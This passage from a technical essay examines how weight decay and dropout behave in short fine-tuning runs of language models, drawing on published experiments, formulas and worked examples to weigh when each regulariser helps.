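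Some recent searches for the best λ test only values that differ little by this measure. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) includes a sweep on Qwen2.5-14B with six values from 0 to 0.1, using 2,048 training examples as the baseline. In the full fine-tuning example above, those values would shrink the weights by between zero and 0.1%. *TLoRA+* (2026) compares λ = 0.05 with λ = 0.1 for a LoRA variant on the language model RoBERTa-large and recommends 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.0001. Over 500 steps, those two settings would shrink the weights by 0.25% and 0.5%. Unless the runs lasted many thousands of steps, the preference for 0.1 is more likely due to chance than to decay.

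### Weights as a moving average of updates

Wang and Aitchison offer another way to see how slowly decay acts. With a constant learning rate, the AdamW step can be rewritten as

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right).$$

The weights are an exponential moving average of the rescaled updates −u/λ. Each step gives the newest update a share of ηλ and reduces the share of everything before it, so anything much older than roughly 1/(ηλ) steps contributes little.

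In the full fine-tuning example with λ = 0.1, this timescale is 1/(0.00002 × 0.1), or 500,000 steps, but the run lasts only 500 steps. The final weights are therefore almost exactly the pretrained weights plus the sum of all the updates, as they would be without decay. For LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, the timescale is 10,000 steps with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps with λ = 1, and only the second is close to the length of the run.

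Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that decay has little effect before this point. They pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules. The value of λ did not affect the course of this change, or the distance between the current and pretrained weights, until training approached 1/(ηλ) steps. Every batch contained newly generated sequences, so the experiment did not test overfitting to repeated examples.

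The moving-average view might suggest raising λ when data are scarce. Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in epochs, stays roughly the same as the dataset grows, so smaller datasets need a larger λ. They trained image classifiers for 100 epochs on subsets of ImageNet, from 80 images per class up to the full 1.28 million images. They also trained a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, half and all of a web-text dataset. In both cases, the best λ fell as the dataset grew.

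All of these models started from random weights, which are not worth preserving, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that hold nearly all of the model's knowledge. To bring the timescale down to 500 steps in the full fine-tuning example, a developer would have to set λ to 100, and decay would then shrink the pretrained weights by 63% over those steps. Any λ small enough to preserve the model is too small to average out its updates.

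### Decay towards zero or towards the pretrained model

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, but in fine-tuning it is much better to stay close to the pretrained weights. For this reason, *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026), a study of models that predict the energies and forces of atomic structures, advises setting weight decay to zero in fine-tuning. In a short run with a small learning rate, ordinary decay barely changes the weights, so it does little harm or good.

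In longer runs, the target matters. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary decay with a pull towards the pretrained weights w⁰, which replaces the decay part of the step with

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\lambda\,(w^0 - w).$$

Decay towards zero made the models lose their internal representations of the missing rules sooner, and sooner still with larger coefficients. A strong enough penalty on distance from the pretrained weights preserved those representations throughout the run, but even the strongest penalty did not delay the change in the models' output, which required only a small movement of the weights. Such a penalty can therefore protect what a model has already learned without stopping it from fitting the new data.

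Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, had proposed such a penalty for image classifiers. They called it L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point. It adds the following to the loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w_S - w_S^0\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert w_N\rVert^2$$

The first term covers the weights that come from the pretrained network. The second covers new layers, such as a classification layer, which have no pretrained values and so decay towards zero. α and β set the strength of the two terms. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds, with as few as 30 images per class in one dataset. Every penalty they tested on distance from the pretrained weights gave higher accuracy than ordinary weight decay.

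Their training runs gave these penalties far more influence than a short AdamW run would. They used gradient descent with momentum for 9,000 steps, at initial learning rates between 0.005 and 0.02. Summed over all steps, the learning rates came to more than 3,000 times the 0.01 total in the full fine-tuning example, and momentum amplified the effect further. There was therefore time for the result to depend on whether the penalty pulled the weights toward zero or toward their pretrained values.

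L2-SP does not always help. In *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) fine-tuned an ImageNet model on four datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images each. L2-SP raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.5% on Caltech 256, the dataset most similar to ImageNet. It lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% on car models and from 93.8% to 93.3% on aircraft. The result for textures is unclear because they describe L2-SP as worse there too, but their table shows a rise from 77.3% to 78.3%. Staying close to the pretrained weights seems to help most when those weights already suit the task.

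A uniform pull also holds back layers that need to change. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, proposed selective projection decay, which decides at each step which layers to pull back. For each layer it computes

$$c_t = -g_t^{\top}(w_{t-1}-w^0),$$

where g is the current gradient. This compares the direction that would lower the loss now with the direction in which the layer has moved so far. If c is negative, moving further the same way would raise the loss on the current batch, and the method pulls the layer back:

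$$w_t = \tilde w_t - \lambda r_t(\tilde w_t - w^0), \qquad r_t = \frac{\max(0,\,d_t-d_{t-1})}{d_t}$$

Here w̃ is the layer's weights after the ordinary Adam step, d<sub>t</sub> is their distance from the pretrained weights, and d<sub>t−1</sub> is that distance before the step. With λ = 1, the method cancels any increase in distance. The ratio r replaces the learning rate in the decay, so a small learning rate does not make the effect of this λ negligible.

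Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. They fine-tuned it to classify clip art and tested it on clip art and four other image styles, including photographs and sketches.

| Method and λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
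| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| Selective projection decay, 1.1 | 0.36 | 79.9% | 44.0% |
| Selective projection decay, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 45.7% |

L2-SP kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve accuracy on either kind of image, and strong settings prevented the model from learning the task. At a similar distance from the starting point, the selective method was more accurate on the other styles, so it mattered which layers moved as well as how far. These results, like those of Li and colleagues and Plested and colleagues, are accuracies, so they do not show whether pulling the model towards its pretrained weights would stop validation loss from rising.

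In LoRA, the pretrained matrix stays frozen, so decaying the added matrices B and A towards zero moves the adapted matrix back towards its pretrained value, which is a better target than zero. Tian and colleagues note that L2-SP and ordinary weight decay are equivalent here. Their selective version of weight decay raised the average score of LLaMA-7B with LoRA on eight commonsense tests from 74.7% to 77.8%. But they took the score for ordinary AdamW from an earlier paper and trained on about 170,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about small datasets.

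Weight decay on LoRA's two factors, B and A, affects the shape of the adapter as well as its size, because penalising their squares favours products that concentrate their effect in a few directions. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports this tendency in GPT-2 after only 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on Shakespeare, and it was stronger at higher λ. Weight decay can make a real difference in a short LoRA run because learning rates are higher and decay pulls the model toward its pretrained weights rather than toward zero. This fits the earlier finding from LoRA ensembles that decay kept validation loss down, although it usually lowered accuracy too.

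### Weight decay as a change in learning rate

Shrinking a layer's weights does not always change what the network computes. Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. If the output of a weight matrix goes straight into such a layer, multiplying the matrix by 0.99 does not change the result, because the normalisation undoes the scaling.

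Weight decay does affect later training. An Adam step has about the same size whether the weights are large or small, so it changes the direction of small weights more. Shrinking the weights by 1% therefore has about the same effect as raising the learning rate by 1%. Wang and Aitchison proved an exact version for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by a positive constant. Two AdamW runs of such a network give identical outputs at every step if they have the same ηλ throughout and the same ratio of initial learning rate to initial weight size, with ε scaled to match. In these networks, weight decay acts through the size of the steps relative to the weights, rather than by directly favouring simpler functions.

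*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) shows roughly how far a different learning rate can replace weight decay in pretraining. It compares small Llama models of five widths with and without decay, each at its best learning rate. Without decay, the lowest validation loss was only 0.005 to 0.037 nats higher than with standard decay, and the best learning rate was twice as high at four of the five widths. A developer who varies λ at a single learning rate may therefore mistake an effect of step size for regularisation.

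The argument does not cover every layer. In LoRA, decay shrinks the adapter but not the frozen matrix, so it changes their sum, and therefore the function, even if normalisation follows. The output layer produces the logits and has no normalisation after it, so shrinking it reduces confidence directly, much as raising the temperature does. But the reduction is tiny in a short run. In the two-class example with a margin of 10, the best temperature was 4.55. Decay would need a λ of about 150 to shrink the output layer by the same factor in the full fine-tuning example, even if the loss did not push the weights back up.

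### Weight decay during pretraining

Pretraining gives weight decay much more time to act. In data-limited pretraining, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that overfitting fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 3. To test whether decay in pretraining also affects how well a model learns later, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to four billion parameters, changing only λ within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks.

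One of their OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, or about 14,300 steps at the batch size used, while the learning rate fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Over that run, λ = 0.1 would shrink the initial weights by about 27% and λ = 1 by about 96%. In the full fine-tuning example, the same coefficients shrink them by 0.1% and 1%.

Stronger weight decay in pretraining led to better performance after fine-tuning. For models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best of the tested values on reasoning tasks was λ = 1, ten times the default. For an OLMo-2 model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, it was 0.3. The OLMo-2 model's validation loss after pretraining was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1. Choosing the base model by this loss would have meant choosing the one trained with 0.1, which did worst of the three after fine-tuning.

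Han and colleagues also fine-tuned 216 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and values of λ (0, 0.1 and 1). The advantage of stronger decay in pretraining remained throughout. Their standard fine-tuning settings were three epochs, batches of 64 and a peak learning rate of 0.00001. With these settings, even λ = 1 would shrink the weights by only about 9% on the larger of the two datasets (395,000 examples) and about 1% on the smaller (about 54,000).

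Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the benefit of stronger weight decay. Models with stronger decay had a smaller gap between training and validation loss after pretraining. Linear classifiers also predicted a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from these models' internal activations. The researchers caution that these correlations do not establish why the models learned better.

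The result may not fully apply to the models that developers usually fine-tune. Many of these were trained on far more than 140 tokens per parameter, and the best λ was already lower at 140 than at 20. Most of the fine-tuning datasets were also large, although the smallest, ARC-Challenge, had 1,119 examples. A developer who starts from a published model cannot change how it was pretrained, but can fine-tune several candidate models on the same examples and compare their task scores.

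## Does dropout work in short fine-tuning runs?

In experiments with runs of two or three epochs, dropout has mostly changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction. It has raised accuracy most clearly when researchers trained on a small dataset for ten epochs or more. This is true even though dropout disturbs the network from the first batch, whereas weight decay takes many steps to change much.

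### Dropout as a penalty on large weights

The effect of dropout is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature x<sub>j</sub> by a weight w<sub>j</sub> and adds up the results to predict y. Dropout multiplies each feature by a random factor m<sub>j</sub>, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. These factors together form the mask. Each factor averages 1, so the prediction stays the same on average, but its variance of p/(1 − p) adds to the squared error:

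$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\sum_j m_j x_j w_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y-\sum_j x_j w_j\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_j^2 w_j^2$$

Averaged over all masks, dropout therefore adds a squared-weight penalty to the ordinary loss. Unlike the weight decay penalty, it depends on the data, because each squared weight is scaled in proportion to the square of its feature.

Suppose two features both equal 1, the target is 1 and p is 0.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the prediction is right without dropout. With dropout, it is 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average squared error is 0.5, which matches the formula. Weights of 1 and 0 are also right without dropout, but their average squared error with dropout is 1. Dropout therefore favours spreading the weight over several features. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 at p = 0.5 but about 0.05 at p = 0.05, the rate in the John O'Bryan run.

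Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to classifiers. For logistic regression with two classes, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2,$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability of the first class for example i. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. The penalty on given weights therefore fades as the model grows confident, whereas an ordinary squared-weight penalty does not.

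A feature that is usually zero also adds little to the penalty, which can help when rare features are informative. In a simulation with 75 training examples, Wager and colleagues put the useful information in 50 features that were each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 useless ones. On test examples where a useful feature was active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a squared-weight penalty. But a rare feature can also be a quirk of one training example, and the penalty then does little to stop a model from using that quirk to memorise the example.

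### The objection about short runs

Dropout's penalty is an average over possible masks, but each training step uses only the masks drawn for it. Huang and Balestriero (2024) argue in *ALLoRA* that fine-tuning is too short for the average to emerge. They analysed a linear model with dropout between LoRA's two factors, A and B. The expected penalty in this model is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared outputs of the adapter's r components, where p is the dropout rate. It starts at zero because B does, and grows with the adapter's contribution.

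They then proved a bound on how far the loss averaged over N random masks is from its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\text{average loss over } N \text{ masks} - \text{expected loss}\big| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss across draws of the masks. With one draw per step, reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. On several datasets, they found that the average was still a poor estimate after hundreds of draws, and concluded that dropout in a short run adds far more noise than regularisation.

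The bound alone does not establish this, because it does not compare the noise with the penalty. In the two-feature example with equal weights, both σ and the penalty are 0.5, so 500 draws are enough to estimate the penalty to within about 5%. Software normally draws a separate mask for every token, so one batch of text averages over thousands of masks. The bound also assumes that the weights stay fixed, but training changes them at every step.

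Huang and Balestriero tested how much the noise from dropout hurts a small image classifier. They pretrained a three-layer network on 4,096 MNIST images of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on another 512. One version used a formula for the expected loss, and the other used randomly drawn dropout masks. The difference in test loss was larger at higher dropout rates. Over the course of training, it peaked after a few hundred steps and then slowly shrank.

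This supports the idea that sampling noise matters most early in training. But both versions include dropout's penalty, so the experiment does not show whether dropout is better than no dropout. The formula is also exact only for a linear model with squared error. A small digit classifier has none of the broad knowledge of a pretrained language model, so the figure of a few hundred steps can't be applied to fine-tuning a language model.

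Their second experiment is more relevant. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-0.5B to identify a person's occupation from a text, using the Bias in Bios dataset, and averaged three runs at each dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Accuracy after 3 epochs | Accuracy after 10 epochs | Best accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.92% | 78.00% | 79.81% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 77.96% | 79.95% | 80.27% | 8 |
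| 0.1 | 77.68% | 80.50% | 80.54% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 77.44% | 80.77% | 80.78% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 77.22% | 80.65% | 80.65% | 10 |

After three epochs, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest accuracy, but it was only 0.7 points below no dropout. After ten epochs, rates of 0.2 and 0.4 were well ahead of no dropout. Much of that lead came from letting the model without dropout train past its best epoch. At a rate of 0.2, the lead is 2.8 points after ten epochs but 1.0 point if each run stops at its best epoch. A developer who uses early stopping should expect a gain closer to 1.0 point.

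At the usual low rates, dropout hardly matters in short runs. Huang and Balestriero trained their own variant of LoRA for two epochs, with dropout at 0.05 and without dropout, across nine model-dataset pairs and three learning rates. The average difference in accuracy was 0.06 points.

The noise that dropout adds to the updates may itself be useful. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, and averaged the loss over several dropout masks at each step. This makes the updates less noisy but leaves the expected loss unchanged, including the penalty that dropout adds to it. Validation performance got worse as the number of masks rose, and adding matching noise back into the updates restored it, so the noise was helping. The penalty helped too, because models trained with 32 masks per step still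 overfitted less than models trained without dropout.

*Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) analyses the individual steps of gradient descent with dropout and finds that, even in a linear model, dropout's connection to the squared-weight penalty is subtler than the averaged loss suggests. Noise that makes dropout deviate from its average penalty is therefore not necessarily harmful. But Wei and colleagues trained their models from random weights for many epochs, so their result does not show that the noise helps within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

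### Gains on small datasets

LoRA can overfit without dropout, even though it trains few parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA trained only 0.22% of the model's parameters, but without dropout its training loss quickly approached zero, and accuracy fell after an early peak. Accuracy also fell when they raised the rank too far.

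Wang and colleagues compared three places to apply dropout inside the transformer. DropKey removes some attention scores before the model converts them into the weights it uses to combine information from different tokens. DropAttention removes some of those weights, and HiddenCut zeroes some values in the feed-forward layers. In its best form, DropKey raised accuracy on RTE from 84.5% to 87.4%, HiddenCut to 87.0% and DropAttention to 86.3%. DropKey and DropAttention produce the same output for the same mask, so they attribute DropAttention's lower accuracy to noisier gradients. Their own method, HiddenKey, which combines DropKey with HiddenCut and penalises differences between the model's predictions under two masks, reached 88.1%.

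Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, applied dropout to the adapter instead. Their method, LoRA Dropout, randomly removes columns of A and rows of B. It does not drop along the rank dimension, because that would reduce the adapter's expressive power. At their dropout rate of p = 0.5, each entry of the product BA becomes zero with probability 2p − p², or 75%. They averaged the loss over four masks at each training step and the model's outputs over four masks at test time.

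The table shows the gains of both methods over LoRA without dropout. Lin, Ma and colleagues used a different model, DeBERTaV3-base. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are gains in correlation multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Training examples | Gain from HiddenKey | Epochs | Gain from LoRA Dropout | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 3.6 | 30 | 2.9 | 50 |
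| MRPC | 3,700 | 1.3 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 2.0 | 40 | 1.5 | 25 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 24 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.7 | 5 |

The largest gains came on the smallest dataset, RTE, but they are the least certain. RTE has only 276 validation questions, so a gain of 3.6 points is ten questions and 2.9 points is eight. Wang and colleagues also tried up to eight dropout rates and ten strengths for the extra penalty, while the comparison model had dropout switched off. Trying that many settings on so few questions can produce an apparent gain by luck. Both methods improved the score on every dataset, which is more convincing.

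These runs were also long for small-data fine-tuning. At the batch sizes used, training on RTE took about 1,200 steps for HiddenKey and 3,900 for LoRA Dropout. The results are therefore consistent with the Bias in Bios experiment, where dropout helped after many epochs, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps in runs of two or three epochs.

HiddenKey's results on text generation may be an exception. Wang and colleagues apparently trained LLaMA2-7B for a single epoch on restaurant descriptions, and HiddenKey raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 66.7 to 69.0. However, that comparison tested dropout and the extra penalty together.

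Placement mattered more in decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Wang and colleagues found that dropout throughout such a model helped little or even did harm, and that results were extremely sensitive to the dropout rate. They suspected that later layers amplify the noise from earlier ones. When they limited dropout to the second half of the layers, the gains returned, and accuracy on RTE rose from 88.5% to 90.3% with LLaMA2-7B. Most developers now fine-tune decoder-only models, so the results from RoBERTa and DeBERTa may overstate how much dropout will help them.

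### An error bound and its limits

Lin, Ma and colleagues also derived a theoretical reason for dropout to narrow the generalisation gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

$$\text{loss on new examples} \le \text{training loss} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\delta}\left(C^2+\frac{24\,C\eta^2}{\Lambda_{\min}+2\lambda_s(2p-p^2)}\right)}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible difference between two losses, η is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the weights, and Λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. λ<sub>s</sub> is the strength of an assumed penalty on the adapter's size. Raising p makes the second fraction smaller, which tightens the limit on the gap. But it also tends to raise the training loss, so the bound does not imply that more dropout is always better.

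The C² term does not depend on dropout. With 2,500 examples, δ = 0.05 and losses that differ by up to 10 nats, it alone allows a gap of 0.63 nats. The researchers also chose the penalty as part of their model of dropout rather than deriving it from the masks. The bound therefore illustrates a trade-off but can't be used to predict when validation loss will rise or to choose a dropout rate.

Their calibration results are more relevant to the diverging losses. LoRA Dropout reduced expected calibration error from 14.5 to 9.9 percentage points on RTE and from 11.0 to 8.6 on MRPC, so the models were less overconfident. Some of this improvement may come from averaging over four masks at test time, which tends to moderate extreme predictions. Accuracy on MRPC and CoLA also fell when the researchers kept dropout in training but left out the test-time averaging. Setting a dropout rate in ordinary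 LoRA software provides neither the four masks per step nor the averaging.

### Dropout in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Large language models are now mostly pretrained without dropout. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 0.1, while the LLaMA paper reports none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained BERT and Pythia models for a single epoch at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

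A single epoch of pretraining repeats little text, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. Small-data fine-tuning repeats every example. *No Train No Gain* (2023) makes the same distinction within pretraining, noting that dropout is known to work when data is repeated. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposes a dropout rate that is zero in the first epoch and rises with each repetition. The absence of dropout from pretraining is therefore not a reason to avoid it in fine-tuning.

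Adding dropout in fine-tuning might disrupt a model pretrained without it, because the model was never trained with missing activations. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all their BERT models with dropout, at 0.1 for two epochs on reading comprehension and at 0.15 for three epochs on sentence pairs. The models pretrained without dropout still did better than those pretrained with it on the first task and slightly better on the second, so moderate dropout in fine-tuning did not cancel their advantage. But the experiments do not show whether dropout helped, because no model was fine-tuned without it. Both datasets were also large, with more than 100,000 examples each.

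The best dropout rate varies across other recent studies. In *FedLoDrop* (2025), which applies dropout to LoRA adapters trained across several devices, accuracy rose with the rate and then fell, and RoBERTa-large's average score declined at 0.3. In *asLLR* (2025), a study of ranking sales leads for car dealers, low and high rates gave better results than those in between. It recommends 0.5, although a single epoch of training worked best in that study. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) also uses 0.5, on a brain-recording model with only 5.8 million parameters. Dropout matched or improved accuracy, and the benefit usually grew with LoRA's rank.

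These studies differ in model, data and placement of dropout, so their dropout rates are not directly comparable. Many developers never try strong dropout. The LoRA experiments in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, include only rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, a range too narrow to show whether strong dropout would help.

### Slower learning and memorisation through noise

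Strong dropout can narrow the generalisation gap simply by slowing training, without improving the model on new cases. When Liu and colleagues pretrained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with dropout, it learned more slowly and less stably, roughly in proportion to the dropout rate. In Huang and Balestriero's MNIST experiment, changing the dropout rate altered the final size of the adapter matrix A by only about 30%, but that of B by more than 500%. Since the adapter has no effect until B grows from zero, strong dropout can slow learning in the whole adapter.

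A smaller gap at a given step is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation. Part of the reduction may be an artefact, because software usually records training loss with dropout switched on. Comparing each run at its own best checkpoint is fairer. On RTE, the version of HiddenKey without the extra penalty slowed the fall in training loss but reached a higher peak accuracy, so in that case dropout did more than delay learning.

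With enough epochs, a model can still memorise a small dataset despite the noise from dropout. The mask changes each time the model sees an example, but the correct answer stays the same. If the model stores the answer across many activations, most masks leave enough of them to recover it. The same spreading of weight lowers the penalty in the linear example.

Take a two-class training example with k features that all contribute equally to the correct answer. Dropout can reduce their combined margin to zero only by removing all of them, which happens with probability p<sup>k</sup>. The model then gives each class 50%, for a loss of ln 2. Under every other mask, the loss approaches zero as the weights grow. The average loss with dropout on therefore falls towards

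$$p^k \ln 2,$$

which is 0.0007 nats for ten features at p = 0.5. With dropout off, the training loss approaches zero.

Helmbold and Long (2014) proved more generally, in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, that dropout's penalty on a linear classifier can stay bounded as the weights grow without limit, although for other data the penalty also grows without limit. In the example, the penalty would grow if some features pointed to the wrong class, because some masks would leave only those features and the classifier would make a confident mistake. A large pretrained model has thousands of activations per layer, so it can store an answer redundantly in many ways. Where it does, the optimiser can keep raising the model's confidence on the training set even with a dropout rate of 0.5.

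## How much can any regulariser do when data are scarce?

In short fine-tuning runs, weight decay often has too little time to take effect, and a model can memorise its examples despite strong dropout. Even a regulariser without these weaknesses, set to the ideal strength, gives only limited help when the dataset is small. An example with a single number to learn shows why.

### A worked example with one observation

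Suppose a task requires some change θ to a pretrained model. Across possible tasks, θ averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The developer has one observation y, which is θ plus noise with a variance of 4, and estimates the change as cy. Setting c = 0 leaves the model untouched, and c = 1 fits the observation exactly. The average squared errors are

$$\text{training error} = 5(1-c)^2, \qquad \text{error on a new observation} = (1-c)^2 + 4c^2 + 4.$$

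In the second formula, (1 − c)² comes from the part of the true effect that the estimate misses, and 4c² comes from the noise in the estimate. The last 4 is the noise in the new observation, which nobody can predict.

Gradient descent starts from the untouched model, where c is 0, and moves c towards 1, so the rows of the table show successive stages of a training run from top to bottom.

| c | Training error | Error on a new observation | Gap |
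|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Adding a squared penalty of strength λ to the training error stops this movement at c = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, c stops at 0.2, the best value, and the error on new observations never rises. With λ = 1, c stops at 0.5, so the error passes its minimum and rises to 5.25, which is worse than the untouched model's.

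The right penalty therefore prevents the rise in this example, but it does not close the gap between training and validation loss. The gap equals 8c, so it is 1.6 at the best setting and disappears only at c = 0. A regulariser strong enough to make the two curves meet here would also stop the model from learning anything.

The best error, 4.8, is 40% below the unregularised error of 8.0 but only 4% below the untouched model's error of 5.0. If θ and the noise are normally distributed, no method can do better on average from this one observation, because 0.2y is then the expected value of θ given y. Real fine-tuning sets usually contain many more examples and less noise, so these proportions don't carry over. Still, a developer should compare a regularised model with the untouched model as well as with an unregularised one.

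### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on images whose labels they had replaced with random ones, an extreme case in which there is no relationship between image and label to learn. The table shows their results for the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

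| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.8% | 0.1% |
| Random | Weight decay and dropout | 91.2% | 0.1% |
| True | None | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| True | Weight decay | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| True | Data augmentation | 92.3% | 73.0% |
| True | All three | 92.2% | 77.8% |

With random labels, the best amount of learning is none (c = 0 in the example). Even with weight decay and dropout, the network still memorised more than 1.1 million of them. The usual regularisers therefore left it enough capacity to memorise, and a good fit to the training set was no evidence that it had found a pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that such networks are not a simple class of models even in effect, although they generalise well on natural data.

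Memorising a small dataset takes little capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d features each. For 1,000 examples with 3,584 features, that is 5,584 weights, about a tenth of the number that rank-8 LoRA trains for a single 3,584 × 3,584 matrix. The proof does not guarantee that training will find weights that fit.

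A regulariser can sometimes prevent memorisation. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, although other networks still fitted them perfectly. The experiments started from random weights and measured accuracy rather than loss, so they don't show how validation loss would behave in fine-tuning.

Regularisation did help with true labels, where all three methods together raised test accuracy by 18 percentage points. Data augmentation alone added 13 points and weight decay alone added 7. Augmentation changes the training images in ways that leave their labels correct, such as cropping them or altering their brightness. This gives the network true information about the task, for example that a darker photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

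### Strong weight decay in pretraining

Much stronger weight decay can help when a model trains from random weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on 200 million tokens of web text. They first kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. Validation loss rose when they trained for too many epochs, and larger models eventually stopped helping. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

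They then tuned λ as well, separately for each model size. The last column of the table gives the timescale of weight decay, 1/(learning rate × λ), calculated from their settings.

| Parameters | Best λ | Learning rate | Epochs | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 417 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 208 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 313 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 313 |

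With these settings, larger models were steadily better again. Extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large model gives a validation loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model at λ = 0.1. The best λ depended on model size, and when Kim and colleagues used 0.8 for every model, larger models were no longer steadily better. They did not tune dropout.

With strong decay, training and validation loss also fell more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. A developer who compared the runs halfway through would have chosen the run that ended with higher loss.

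*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) confirms the benefit of strong decay on 100 million tokens, for diffusion models as well as autoregressive ones. But decay does not remove the cost of repetition. In its simplest form, the scaling law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds the following penalty to the validation loss:

$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

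Here R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the fitted coefficient P by about 70%. Training could then repeat the data about 3.3 times as often for the same penalty, but each repetition still added to the penalty.

### Continued pretraining without a gain from weight decay

Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on a pretrained model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text and measured its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. An ensemble here is a group of separately trained models whose logits are averaged for each prediction.

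| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B before further training | 24.25% |
| One pass, batches of 512 | 30.59% |
| One pass, batches of 64 | 34.48% |
| Four passes, batches of 64 | 35.82% |
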